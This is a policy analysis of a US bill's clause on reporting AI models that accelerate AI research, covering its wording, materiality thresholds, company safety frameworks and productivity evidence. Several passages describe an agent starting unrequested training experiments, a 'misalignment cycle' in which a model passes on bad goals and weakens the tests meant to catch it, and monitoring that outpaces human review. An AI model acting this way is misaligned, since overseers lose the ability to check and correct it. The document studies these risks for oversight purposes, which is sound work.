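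A developer could also exploit the word by adding a line to the system prompt that tells its agents to improve the company's AI systems whenever they see a chance. Any research the agents later began would then follow from a prompt, so the developer would have a good argument that it owed no report, even though the model's ability had not changed.

#### The press release says "autonomously"

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's press release does not use the word "unprompted". His office described the clause as covering evidence that a model can "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems", and elsewhere referred to a model that can "autonomously improve itself". An autonomous worker needs little supervision, whoever assigned the work. If the clause meant this, it would cover an agent that received a research question on Monday and returned a trained model and a written analysis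 on Friday. The release also omits "materially" and says that the model "can" accelerate development, whereas the bill requires that it "has demonstrated" the ability.

The bill's purpose supports the autonomy reading, as does the aim of giving the clause some practical effect, but the bill's wording mostly counts against it. Subparagraph (B), on the theft of model weights, covers a model "autonomously attempting" to copy its weights out. Courts generally presume that a legislature that uses different words in neighbouring provisions means different things, so the presence of "autonomously" in (B) suggests that "unprompted" in the AI-research clause means something else. A press release is weak evidence against this inference, because American judges give limited weight even to what sponsors say in debate, and Congress doesn't vote on press releases. The autonomy reading is possible, but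 a court that followed the text closely would probably prefer the initiative reading.

Even under the autonomy reading, much would depend on how autonomous the model had to be. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. If the clause required a model to run the whole process without people, then on OpenAI's account no developer would have anything to report yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses less demanding language, describing the company's Astra model as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws "without a person guiding each step". With that wording, an engineer would know what to look for, regardless of who made the request.

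#### Research done in tests

The remaining possibility is that "unprompted" describes behaviour that no test elicited. Subparagraph (A) has roughly this exclusion for deceptive behaviour, so the drafters were clearly thinking about the difference between what a model does in use and what evaluators can make it do. This reading would cover far more than the others, because ordinary work at an engineer's request is not a test. But the exclusion in (A) is a long passage with three conditions, and it is hard to believe that the drafters meant a single word to have a similar effect here. Excluding tests would also be odd in a clause about research ability, since developers learn about that ability largely by testing for it.

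Word order makes the same problem worse under every reading. "When unprompted" comes directly before "has demonstrated", so it seems to describe the demonstration. Because a test begins with an instruction, a developer could tell a model to carry out a research project, watch it do months of work unaided, and still say that the model had demonstrated its ability only when prompted. If the drafters had written "the ability, when unprompted, to accelerate", a test might have been enough, provided it showed what the model would do without a request.

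Developers would probably resolve such doubts in their own favour, as some European experience suggests. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty was uncertain. The institute recommends reading that duty in light of its purpose. American courts are less willing to do this when the text supports a different reading. They also hesitate to uphold a penalty against a company that had no fair notice of what the law required, so a developer that relied on the initiative reading would have a good defence even if a court later rejected that reading.

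### "Materially"

"Material" has its most developed meaning in American securities law, which often requires companies to tell investors about material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the test to people buying and selling shares. For events that might never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, it told judges to weigh both the event's probability and its size, so an unlikely event can be material if it would transform the company.

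The Court has refused to set a numerical threshold for materiality. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), it rejected a drug company's argument that reports of patients losing their sense of smell were immaterial because they were too few to be statistically significant. Securities and Exchange Commission staff had taken a similar position on accounting errors in 1999, advising that companies could not rely solely on the common rule of thumb that errors below 5 percent are immaterial.

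This test depends on whether information would matter to a particular kind of person making a particular decision. To apply it to the AI-research clause, a court would have to replace the shareholder with a Commerce Department official, and it is not obvious what that official would be deciding, since Commerce would have no clear power to halt a model. Companies can also tolerate a flexible standard in securities law because they have audited accounts, share prices that react to news, and decades of court decisions. AI developers have no comparable record of how fast their research progresses.

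Elsewhere, the U.S. House of Representatives text refers to "material information" and "material incidents", which is close to the securities usage. But in the AI-research clause, "materially" modifies a verb, so it describes the size of an effect. Lawyers often read the adverb as "substantially", or at least as more than trivially. The size of an effect can differ from its importance to an official. A 5 percent gain at the leading laboratory might matter a great deal, while a doubling at a laboratory three years behind might not.

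Whichever sense applies, judging whether a model materially accelerates research requires a baseline. Suppose engineers on a 100-day research project spend 40 days writing code and 60 days waiting for experiments and studying the results. A new model that makes coding five times as fast cuts the coding to 8 days and the total to 68, so the project is about one and a half times as fast. The next AI model may still arrive no sooner if the company already uses all its chips and can't run extra experiments in the time saved. A developer could honestly report the speedup for coding, for the project, or for the next model's arrival.

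Anthropic ran into this difficulty in its own safety policy. One version set a threshold for AI that could double the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and the company had to issue a clarification. Moran's bill, which would penalize a failure to report, is less specific than Anthropic's original wording.

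The period of comparison also matters. If each new version of a model makes research 10 percent faster than the version before, the compounded gain after eight versions is about 2.1 times the original speed. A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor might never find a material change. A developer that used a fixed date as its baseline would see the doubling, but that comparison gets harder every year. To measure how fast its staff would work without AI, a company would have to take the tools away from some of them, and after a few years those people may no longer work as they did before they had the tools.

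It is also unclear whose research has to go faster, because the clause mentions no research team, company or industry as the point of reference. A model might help new engineers a lot and experienced ones hardly at all, or it might help the developer's competitors more than the developer if they are further behind.

### The work and the systems that the clause covers

Accelerating work means finishing it sooner, while automating it means having a machine do what people did. A model can do one without the other. It might suggest ideas that save a team of scientists months while they still do all the work, or it might take over checking experimental results at the same speed as the staff who used to do it. Because the clause uses "or", either is enough. "Materially" probably applies to both verbs, since otherwise a model that took over one trivial chore would meet the condition.

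Definitions also differ in how much work a model has to take over. Fist and colleagues call AI research and development "fully automated" when AI systems run the entire process, and "automated" when any use of AI speeds it up. A court that adopted the broader definition would find automation in every AI company. In a March 2025 policy update, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic set separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress. These thresholds require different measurements, such as the share of work that people no longer do for the first and the time a project takes for the second.

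The five kinds of work overlap, and on a broad reading they cover nearly everything a laboratory does. "Engineering" could include designing the chips that models run on. Fist and colleagues count both chip design and chip manufacturing among the engineering tasks that researchers should measure. "Evaluation" could include using one model to grade another's answers, a common practice that already replaces much human grading. "Improvement" could include a customer adjusting a model for use in an insurance office. A narrower reading would treat the five words as describing a single activity, making new and stronger models, and would exclude the customer's adjustment and perhaps the work on chips.

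Neither reading distinguishes between research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. A model that greatly sped up the search for dangerous flaws in other models would count as accelerating "evaluation". Officials would probably want to know about it, since the same skill may help in building the next model, but a developer might not expect its safety work to be on a list of dangerous capabilities.

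Finally, the bill does not define "advanced artificial intelligence systems". Its definition of artificial intelligence is very broad and includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", so only the word "advanced" narrows the term. It might cover only systems as capable as the covered models, or it might also cover a specialized system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is advanced in its field but can't write code. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines the same term as a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that bill in September 2025. Under it, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

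That definition would be easy to apply in Moran's bill, but like other compute thresholds, it would exclude capable systems trained with less compute. If a model helped its developer train an equally strong successor with fewer than 10^26 operations, that would be an important advance in AI research, but the successor would not count as an "advanced" system.

### Five cases

The table shows how each meaning of "unprompted" would treat five situations, assuming that the facts satisfy everything else in the clause.

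| Case | No input at all | Nobody asked for AI research | No step-by-step direction | Not elicited by a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that writes most of a company's code on request | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only for long tasks it does alone | Covered |
| Agent with a broad goal that starts its own training experiments | Not covered | Covered, unless the goal itself calls for AI research | Covered | Covered |
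| Narrow system that speeds up one computing routine | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it searches alone | Covered |
| Outside customer who uses the model to improve a rival model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the model works alone | Covered |
| Ability that appears only when many agents and tools work together | Not covered | Not covered if a person assigned the research | Covered | Covered |

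The coding agent is the most common case. It writes programs when engineers ask for them, so on the initiative reading there is nothing to report. The other elements are easier to meet but still cause problems. A company whose model writes most of its code has automated much of its programming but may not have accelerated its research, because people may spend the time saved reading and correcting the code. A developer that considered only acceleration might conclude that it had no duty to report, even though the word "automate" already applied.

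Suppose a company tells an agent to find out why customers are abandoning its coding assistant and to fix the problem. The agent decides that the underlying model is too weak and starts a series of training experiments on chips it has permission to use. Nobody asked for AI research, so the clause applies on the initiative reading. It probably wouldn't apply if the company had instead told the agent to raise the assistant's score on a programming test, even if the experiments were identical. No other subparagraph clearly covers the event, and (A) doesn't fit because the agent has evaded no oversight and gained no unauthorized access. The drafters probably had this sort of event in mind, yet whether the clause covers it depends on how the company phrased its request.

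A system that speeds up a single routine raises the question of how large a speedup must be to count as material. Training a model involves repeating a few mathematical operations an enormous number of times. If one routine accounts for 30 percent of training time and the system cuts the time it takes by a fifth, training takes 6 percent less time, and a 100-day run ends six days early. Few people would call that material, although the routine itself has become 25 percent faster. But the saving applies to every later run, and the savings from ten such discoveries would add up. The narrow system may also escape the clause because the Secretary might never designate it as a covered model. If a general-purpose covered model made the same discovery, the developer's duty to report it would depend only on the meanings of "materially" and "unprompted".

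The clause doesn't specify whose research has to benefit, so it also covers an outside customer's use of the model for research that improves a rival's model. The customer owes no report unless it is itself a covered developer, and the company that does owe one may know little about what the customer is doing. A customer can also improve a rival model without asking for any research, by putting millions of ordinary questions to the model and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Fist and colleagues recommend that federal agencies help American companies counter distillation by adversaries. The clause is better read as requiring the model to do some of the research or engineering itself. Distillation accelerates a competitor's development in a loose sense, but if that were enough, almost any capable model would meet the clause, because its answers would be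 useful for training a weaker one.

The last case depends on the words "a covered model". Suppose one copy of a model does research poorly, but 200 copies do it well when one proposes ideas, others write code, and others look for mistakes. Under a federal statute on interpretation, singular words in Acts of Congress normally include the plural, so the number of copies shouldn't matter. That rule doesn't establish that the clause covers an ability that depends on search tools, special software or another company's model, because a developer could argue that the ability belongs to the combination rather than the model.

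That argument is weak, since no model does anything without some software around it. OpenAI itself attributed a dangerous cyber capability to Astra based on what it can do "with the right tools and access". But the case complicates timing, because somebody may build the right combination a year after the model's release, and an old model will then demonstrate a new ability without any change to its weights. The agents would also prompt one another, and the clause doesn't say whether a message from one copy of a model to another counts as a prompt.

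### Clearer wording

The replacements in the right-hand column are the author's own and are not taken from any bill. The percentages are placeholders, and Congress or the Secretary would need to set the actual figures based on evidence.

| Words in the bill | Fault | Replacement (author's own wording) |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | Could mean a remark or a proof | "Test results, internal measurements or records of use indicating" |
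| "a covered model" | Silent on combinations | "one or more covered models, alone or together with other models, tools or software" |
| "when unprompted" | May exclude work done on request | "whether or not a person requested the work" |
| "materially accelerate" | No baseline | "can reduce by at least 25 percent the total time that skilled people need for reference projects chosen by the Secretary" |
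| "or automate" | No stated degree | "or can complete at least half of the tasks in those projects without a person directing or reviewing each step" |
| The five activities | Could include copying a model's answers | Keep the list, and add "but not merely by supplying outputs on which another person trains a model" |
| "advanced artificial intelligence systems" | Undefined | "models that match or exceed the capabilities of a covered model, whoever develops them" |

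Reference projects would be complete AI research projects for which officials had already recorded how long skilled people took. They would supply a fixed baseline and include the waiting and checking that a test of coding speed leaves out. Under this wording, the company with the coding agent would report once its agent cut the time for these projects by a quarter, and the company with the narrow system usually would not have to report. A developer would report its model's ability based on its own information, so it would not have to find out what each customer was doing. Congress could ask for a further report when the time saved passed 50 percent, so that a series of small improvements didn't go unreported and developers didn't have to file again for every version.

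This approach has drawbacks. Reference projects would go out of date as methods changed, and developers might train their models on them. Congress would also have to require developers to run the projects, since a company that ran no tests would have few results to report. And under the new wording, officials would get no special notice when a model began AI research on its own initiative. Congress could cover that with a separate item, again in the author's own words: "any instance in which a covered model began AI research that no person had requested". A developer would report such an event regardless of its effect on the speed of research.

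The Secretary could fix some of these faults without Congress. The bill directs the Secretary to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity", and regulations could set a baseline for "materially" and define an advanced system, but they could hardly delete "when unprompted". The Secretary might instead cover research done on request by using subparagraph (G), which allows additions to the list of reportable capabilities. A developer could object in court, with some force, that Congress specifically limited the AI research capability to unprompted research, and that a general power to add items can't remove a specific limit.

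An amendment would be safer and is easy to make at this stage, since the U.S. House of Representatives has referred the bill, H.R. 9477, to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

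## Compressed development timelines as a risk

In the AI-research clause, the words "significantly compress timelines" follow "including in ways that could". American courts usually treat words after "including" as examples of the general rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941). A developer could therefore have to report a model that materially accelerates AI research even if no stronger model will arrive any sooner.

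If Congress deleted the word "including", the example would become a requirement and the clause would cover less. It would no longer cover a model that automated work without speeding it up, or one that sped up coding at a company where a chip shortage determines when the next system arrives. The developer would also have to estimate when the next system would have arrived without the model's help, which is harder than timing a research project. The clause would still be fairly easy to meet because it says "could". And since the phrase mentions deployment as well as development, a model that halved the time needed for testing before release would qualify even if training took just as long.

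Because the phrase is an example, it matters mainly for interpretation. A court might use it to decide how large an effect must be to count as "material". The U.S. House of Representatives text contains no explanation of why faster AI research might be dangerous, and this phrase is the only part of the clause from which a reader can infer the reason.

### The argument for early notice

People who consider compression dangerous usually argue along these lines:

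1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. AI capabilities then improve more in each calendar month than they used to.
3. Safety testing, technical standards and legislation go on taking about as long as before.
4. Each test, standard or law therefore has to cope with a larger change in capability.
5. So governments need to learn early that research is speeding up.

The argument is about how much time people have to find out whether a model is dangerous and do something about it, so it doesn't depend on any particular model being dangerous.

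*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this risk. Its co-authors include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It describes this as uncertain but plausible, and calls for governments to prepare beforehand because events would move faster than normal policymaking.

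ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, applies the same reasoning to regulation. It proposes that a regulator update minimum safety standards on a fixed cycle and that examiners check whether developers meet them. ARI concedes that this works only if AI capabilities advance slowly enough for the cycles to keep up. It therefore proposes a separate disclosure program for automated AI research, the only danger on its list to receive one.

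Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He is worried partly about his own company's methods. In a passage quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), he wrote that much remains to be done before alignment training "keeps up with the growth in model capabilities". Alignment training should make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. If it improves more slowly than model capabilities, shorter development timelines widen the gap.

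### How much time AI can save

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a project's work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The denominator is the project's new length as a fraction of the old one. The unchanged work still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated work shrinks to *p*/*s*. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computer processors in 1967.

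If AI makes 80 percent of the work on a project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 percent of its original time (0.2 + 0.08). It goes about 3.6 times as fast, so 24 months of work take less than seven. If AI makes only half of the work ten times as fast, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

The table's last two columns show how much progress would occur between regular reviews, measured in months at the old pace.

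| Share of work made ten times as fast | Overall speed-up | Length of a 24-month project | Progress per quarterly review | Progress per annual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 24 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 13.2 months | 5.5 months | 22 months |
| 80% | 3.6 | 6.7 months | 11 months | 43 months |
| 95% | 6.9 | 3.5 months | 21 months | 83 months |

With 80 percent of the work accelerated, a quarterly review of a company would cover nearly as much change as an annual review used to, and an annual review would cover more than three and a half years of progress at the old pace. These columns are based on the assumption that capabilities rise in proportion to the research completed, which may overstate progress because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

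Under the same formula, the overall speed-up grows most when the last human tasks are accelerated. Raising the accelerated share from 50 to 60 percent increases the speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.2, but raising it from 90 to 100 percent increases it from 5.3 to 10. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each step towards full automation adds more speed than the one before, so a company under competitive pressure has a growing incentive to remove whatever people still do. They quote Anthropic's figure that around 80 percent of the time in sessions with its Claude models is spent waiting for human input. Eliminating that wait would make those sessions five times as fast. Some of the waiting is probably just delay, but some of it is people checking the work.

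### Compute, experiments and other bottlenecks

The main objection, which follows from the same formula, is that a project can never take less time than the work AI doesn't speed up. If half of the work stays at human speed, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. A 24-month project that includes one three-month training run can't go more than eight times as fast unless somebody shortens the run.

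Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applied similar reasoning to coding in a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Faster coding lets a company test more product ideas, but the company may find good ones about as often as before. A commenter quantified this limit, arguing that if researchers spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, faster coding can at most double the code they produce. Kwa noted that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. They have some reason to, because researchers who can code faster can change how they work, for example by trying an idea instead of debating it.

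The supply of chips may limit AI progress more than researchers' time does. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher cited by Pistillo and colleagues, estimated that a laboratory staffed by all the most brilliant people in the world would probably make less progress than is made today if it had a hundredth of the compute. Chan and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether compute is such a strong limit. Based on the limited data available, improvements in AI software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if research experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, and AI might improve those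 predictions.

Data could also become scarce. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. Timelines are therefore likely to compress unevenly, and officials could see a model's ability to attack software jump suddenly while its ability to design a virus improves slowly.

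Chan and colleagues answer that a feedback loop might overcome these limits once AI does all of the research. They model it with an equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, better software means more or better AI researchers, so in the model *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

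Averaging earlier estimates for three branches of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

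This should not be treated as a forecast, because the equation leaves out limits on compute and data and starts from full automation, which hasn't happened. In two of the three branches, the 90 percent interval for the ratio of λ to β extends below 1, where progress slows over time. The estimates also come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from extra chips. All the later doublings together take only about 19 months, so the equation implies that software quality becomes infinite roughly two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme.

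*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that for that kind of runaway growth, the time each system takes to help build its successor would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if each successor needs a training run that takes weeks, however clever the researchers are. Ord also describes slower patterns of growth that are still faster than exponential, so his result makes only the most extreme compression of timelines unlikely.

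The bottlenecks are good reasons to doubt that a decade of progress will fit into a few months, but they are a much weaker objection to a reporting duty. A company that only ever accelerates half of its work still fits 22 months of progress into a year. The bottlenecks are also hard to judge from outside, because the companies hold most of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues therefore want mandatory reporting partly to find out whether compute, data or slow experiments are holding research back. ARI similarly argues that disclosure would help settle whether automated research produces runaway acceleration or a loop that stalls. Sceptics who expect it to stall therefore have as much reason as anyone else to want disclosure.

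### Whether safeguards can speed up too

If AI development speeds up, more progress will occur before a new law takes effect. The RAISE Act's duties begin just over a year after the governor signed it. At 3.6 times the old pace, developers would have made more than three and a half years of progress in that time, measured at the old pace. They would make about 21 months of progress in the 180 days that Moran's bill allows for regulations.

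Safety testing is different because AI can help with it. Chan and colleagues point to AI systems that worked on a safety research problem without supervision and found better solutions than human experts had. They also expect attack and defence to keep pace in mostly digital fields, such as cybersecurity, since AI would speed up both. The danger is greater where defence requires physical work. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time.

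Even in software, some safety work has to stay slow because its purpose is to have a person check, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If people must do half of a six-month safety review themselves, AI can at best cut the review to three months. At 3.6 times the old pace of development, almost 11 months' worth of progress would happen during that review, compared with six months' worth before AI.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that people already review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI activity that automated monitors flag each week. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years. Anthropic would presumably assign more staff in an emergency, but it might not find enough people who understood the work.

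A developer could let AI do the human half as well. That is safe only if the AI doing the checking is trustworthy, which developers can't yet establish reliably. Pachocki has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree", and standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with the wrong goals helps to train its successor, passes those goals on, and weakens the tests meant to detect them. Nobody has shown a full cycle of this kind, but the possibility means that developers can't rely on automated safety research to offset faster capability research, because the same flaw could affect both.

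Governments could also respond faster. Chan and colleagues recommend using AI in policymaking and writing emergency plans in advance. A reporting duty already in force is a modest example of advance preparation, since officials could ask what was happening without waiting for a new law.

### Benefits, national advantage and ordinary competition

Faster AI progress could also bring benefits sooner. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing that might otherwise arrive years or decades later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and material abundance for everyone, alongside a long list of dangers. Delaying medical advances by two years would seriously harm someone with a fatal illness.

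This is a strong argument against slowing research without good cause, and Chan and colleagues accept that delay has drawbacks. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report, because a developer that files a report under Moran's bill can continue its research the next day. The burden is the staff time needed to write the report, plus the risk that a future Congress will use what it learns to justify stricter rules.

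If American companies can compress their development timelines, the United States may pull ahead of China, and some people will see that as the goal. Anthropic, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, has argued that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". But Chan and colleagues warn that a state expecting a rival to turn a small lead into a decisive one might threaten or attack it first.

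The clause accommodates both views because it refers to developments that could have "serious implications" for national security, and those implications need not be harmful. A government that hoped to benefit from a sudden lead would want to know about it at least as much as a government that feared one. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often advises the US government, recommends a strategy of "Freedom of Action", in which the country spends money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. Officials would struggle to keep those options open if they learned of an acceleration a year after it began.

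Secrecy is a more practical concern. A report that a model has halved the time needed to build its successor would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, particularly if it explained how. Moran's bill requires the Secretary to establish procedures for protecting reports, but every agency that receives a copy is another target.

Finally, developers might object that the clause treats their ordinary business as a hazard. Every AI company hires engineers, buys chips and improves its software to finish its next model sooner, and most now use their own models for this too. On this view, a law that makes compressed timelines reportable would require companies to report when this ordinary work succeeds.

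A reporting duty doesn't have to imply that anyone has done something wrong. American companies must notify federal antitrust officials before large mergers, most of which are lawful and go ahead. A stronger objection is that if all developers are constantly compressing their timelines, officials need some way to separate a break in the trend from the trend itself. Chan and colleagues draw that distinction when they contrast an intelligence explosion with the fast but largely steady progress of recent years, while the bill relies on the word "significantly" to draw it.

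### Company thresholds for compression

Several developers have had to quantify "significantly" for their own safety frameworks. These frameworks list capabilities, including AI research, that would require the developers to add safeguards.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at two years of progress in a single year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were additional computing power. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth is 35 times 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. The policy has changed several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic said in a November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it may soon meet the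 policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

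Google DeepMind also set two levels in its February 2025 framework. One covered AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, such as twice as fast. The other covered a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the team's cost.

The last column of the table uses Amdahl's law to show how much of the work AI would have to make ten times as fast to produce each speed-up, if nothing else changed.

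| Threshold | Speed-up | Baseline | Share of work made ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2 | Early 2018 to early 2024 | 56% |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Substantial", for example 2 | 2020 to 2024 | 56% |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | 5, for several months | 2024 | 89% |

A statute could easily adopt one of these numbers. Moran's bill requires the Secretary to describe clearly what developers must report, so regulations could state that doubling the pace counts as significant compression. The rest of each company's definition is harder to adopt.

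One difficulty is choosing the baseline, because progress has been faster since 2024, so a doubling of the 2018 to 2024 pace is a lower bar than a doubling of the pace since then. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Chan and colleagues note that this length used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. By this measure the pace has more than doubled, but companies also spent far more on chips in those years, so the data don't show that AI caused the speedup. A statutory threshold would have to isolate AI's contribution, as Anthropic's policy does with the phrase "attributable to AI", and somebody would then have to estimate it.

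A threshold based on sustained results also delays reports. If a developer must observe a fivefold pace for three months before reporting, it will by then have made as much progress as it previously made in 15 months. Anthropic's 2025 wording was better suited to early warning because it counted projected as well as observed acceleration. However, projections are easier to dispute, and a developer that didn't want to report could choose a low one.

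It also matters who decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that research could accelerate substantially before the stage the company was concerned with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, but if a reporting duty depended only on whether a company believed it had crossed its own threshold, officials would have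 little basis for checking that belief.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. If a statute required each developer to report when a model reached the developer's own threshold, the developer could postpone the duty by raising the threshold, and two companies with equally capable models could face different duties. ARI's blueprint would address this by having the regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks, including when a developer must notify the government, and by preventing those standards from being weakened.

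The simplest course is for Congress or the Secretary to set a numerical threshold and a common test. Doubling the pace of research would cut the time needed for the reference projects suggested earlier by 50 percent, and OpenAI's fivefold pace would cut it by 80 percent. If developers had to file a first report when the saving reached 25 percent, which makes research about 1.3 times as fast, officials would learn of the speedup well before either company threshold was met. They would also receive more reports about models that turn out not to matter much, which seems acceptable if the reports are short.

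## What evidence developers have that AI speeds up their research

AI companies already have a good deal of "evidence" in the AI-research clause's sense. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose 2026 figures range from less than 2 to more than 50 because they measure different things.

| Measured at Anthropic in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after a Claude model rewrote it | About 52 times the original speed |
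| Productivity reported in the autumn by staff using the best internal model | About 12 times what they expected without AI |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Output reported by research staff in March | About 4 times what they expected without AI |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

People set the goals for nearly all the work behind these figures. If "unprompted" means that nobody asked for the research, almost none of this evidence counts, however large the figures. On the looser readings, it matters whether the figures show that a model has accelerated or automated AI research, and by how much.

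### Code that AI writes

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines of production code it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

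The share of code that AI writes depends heavily on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have put theirs at 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, the press reported him saying that this was already true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it was not. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of his company's new code. AI then mostly suggested code for an engineer to accept, whereas an agent in 2026 can write and test whole files, so the Google and Anthropic figures describe different ways of working.

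Under Moran's bill, a high share of AI-written code would be good evidence that a model automates "engineering", but not that it accelerates the work, because the share doesn't measure time. Writing code may also stop being the slow part of the job. Anthropic found that as staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

Lines of code per engineer per day at least measures output over time. Anthropic's figure was flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. A developer with only this figure would have evidence of acceleration on a broad reading of the clause, but could not tell how much faster its research was going.

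### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 a model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

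Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index behind these figures on Slack messages and other internal work records.

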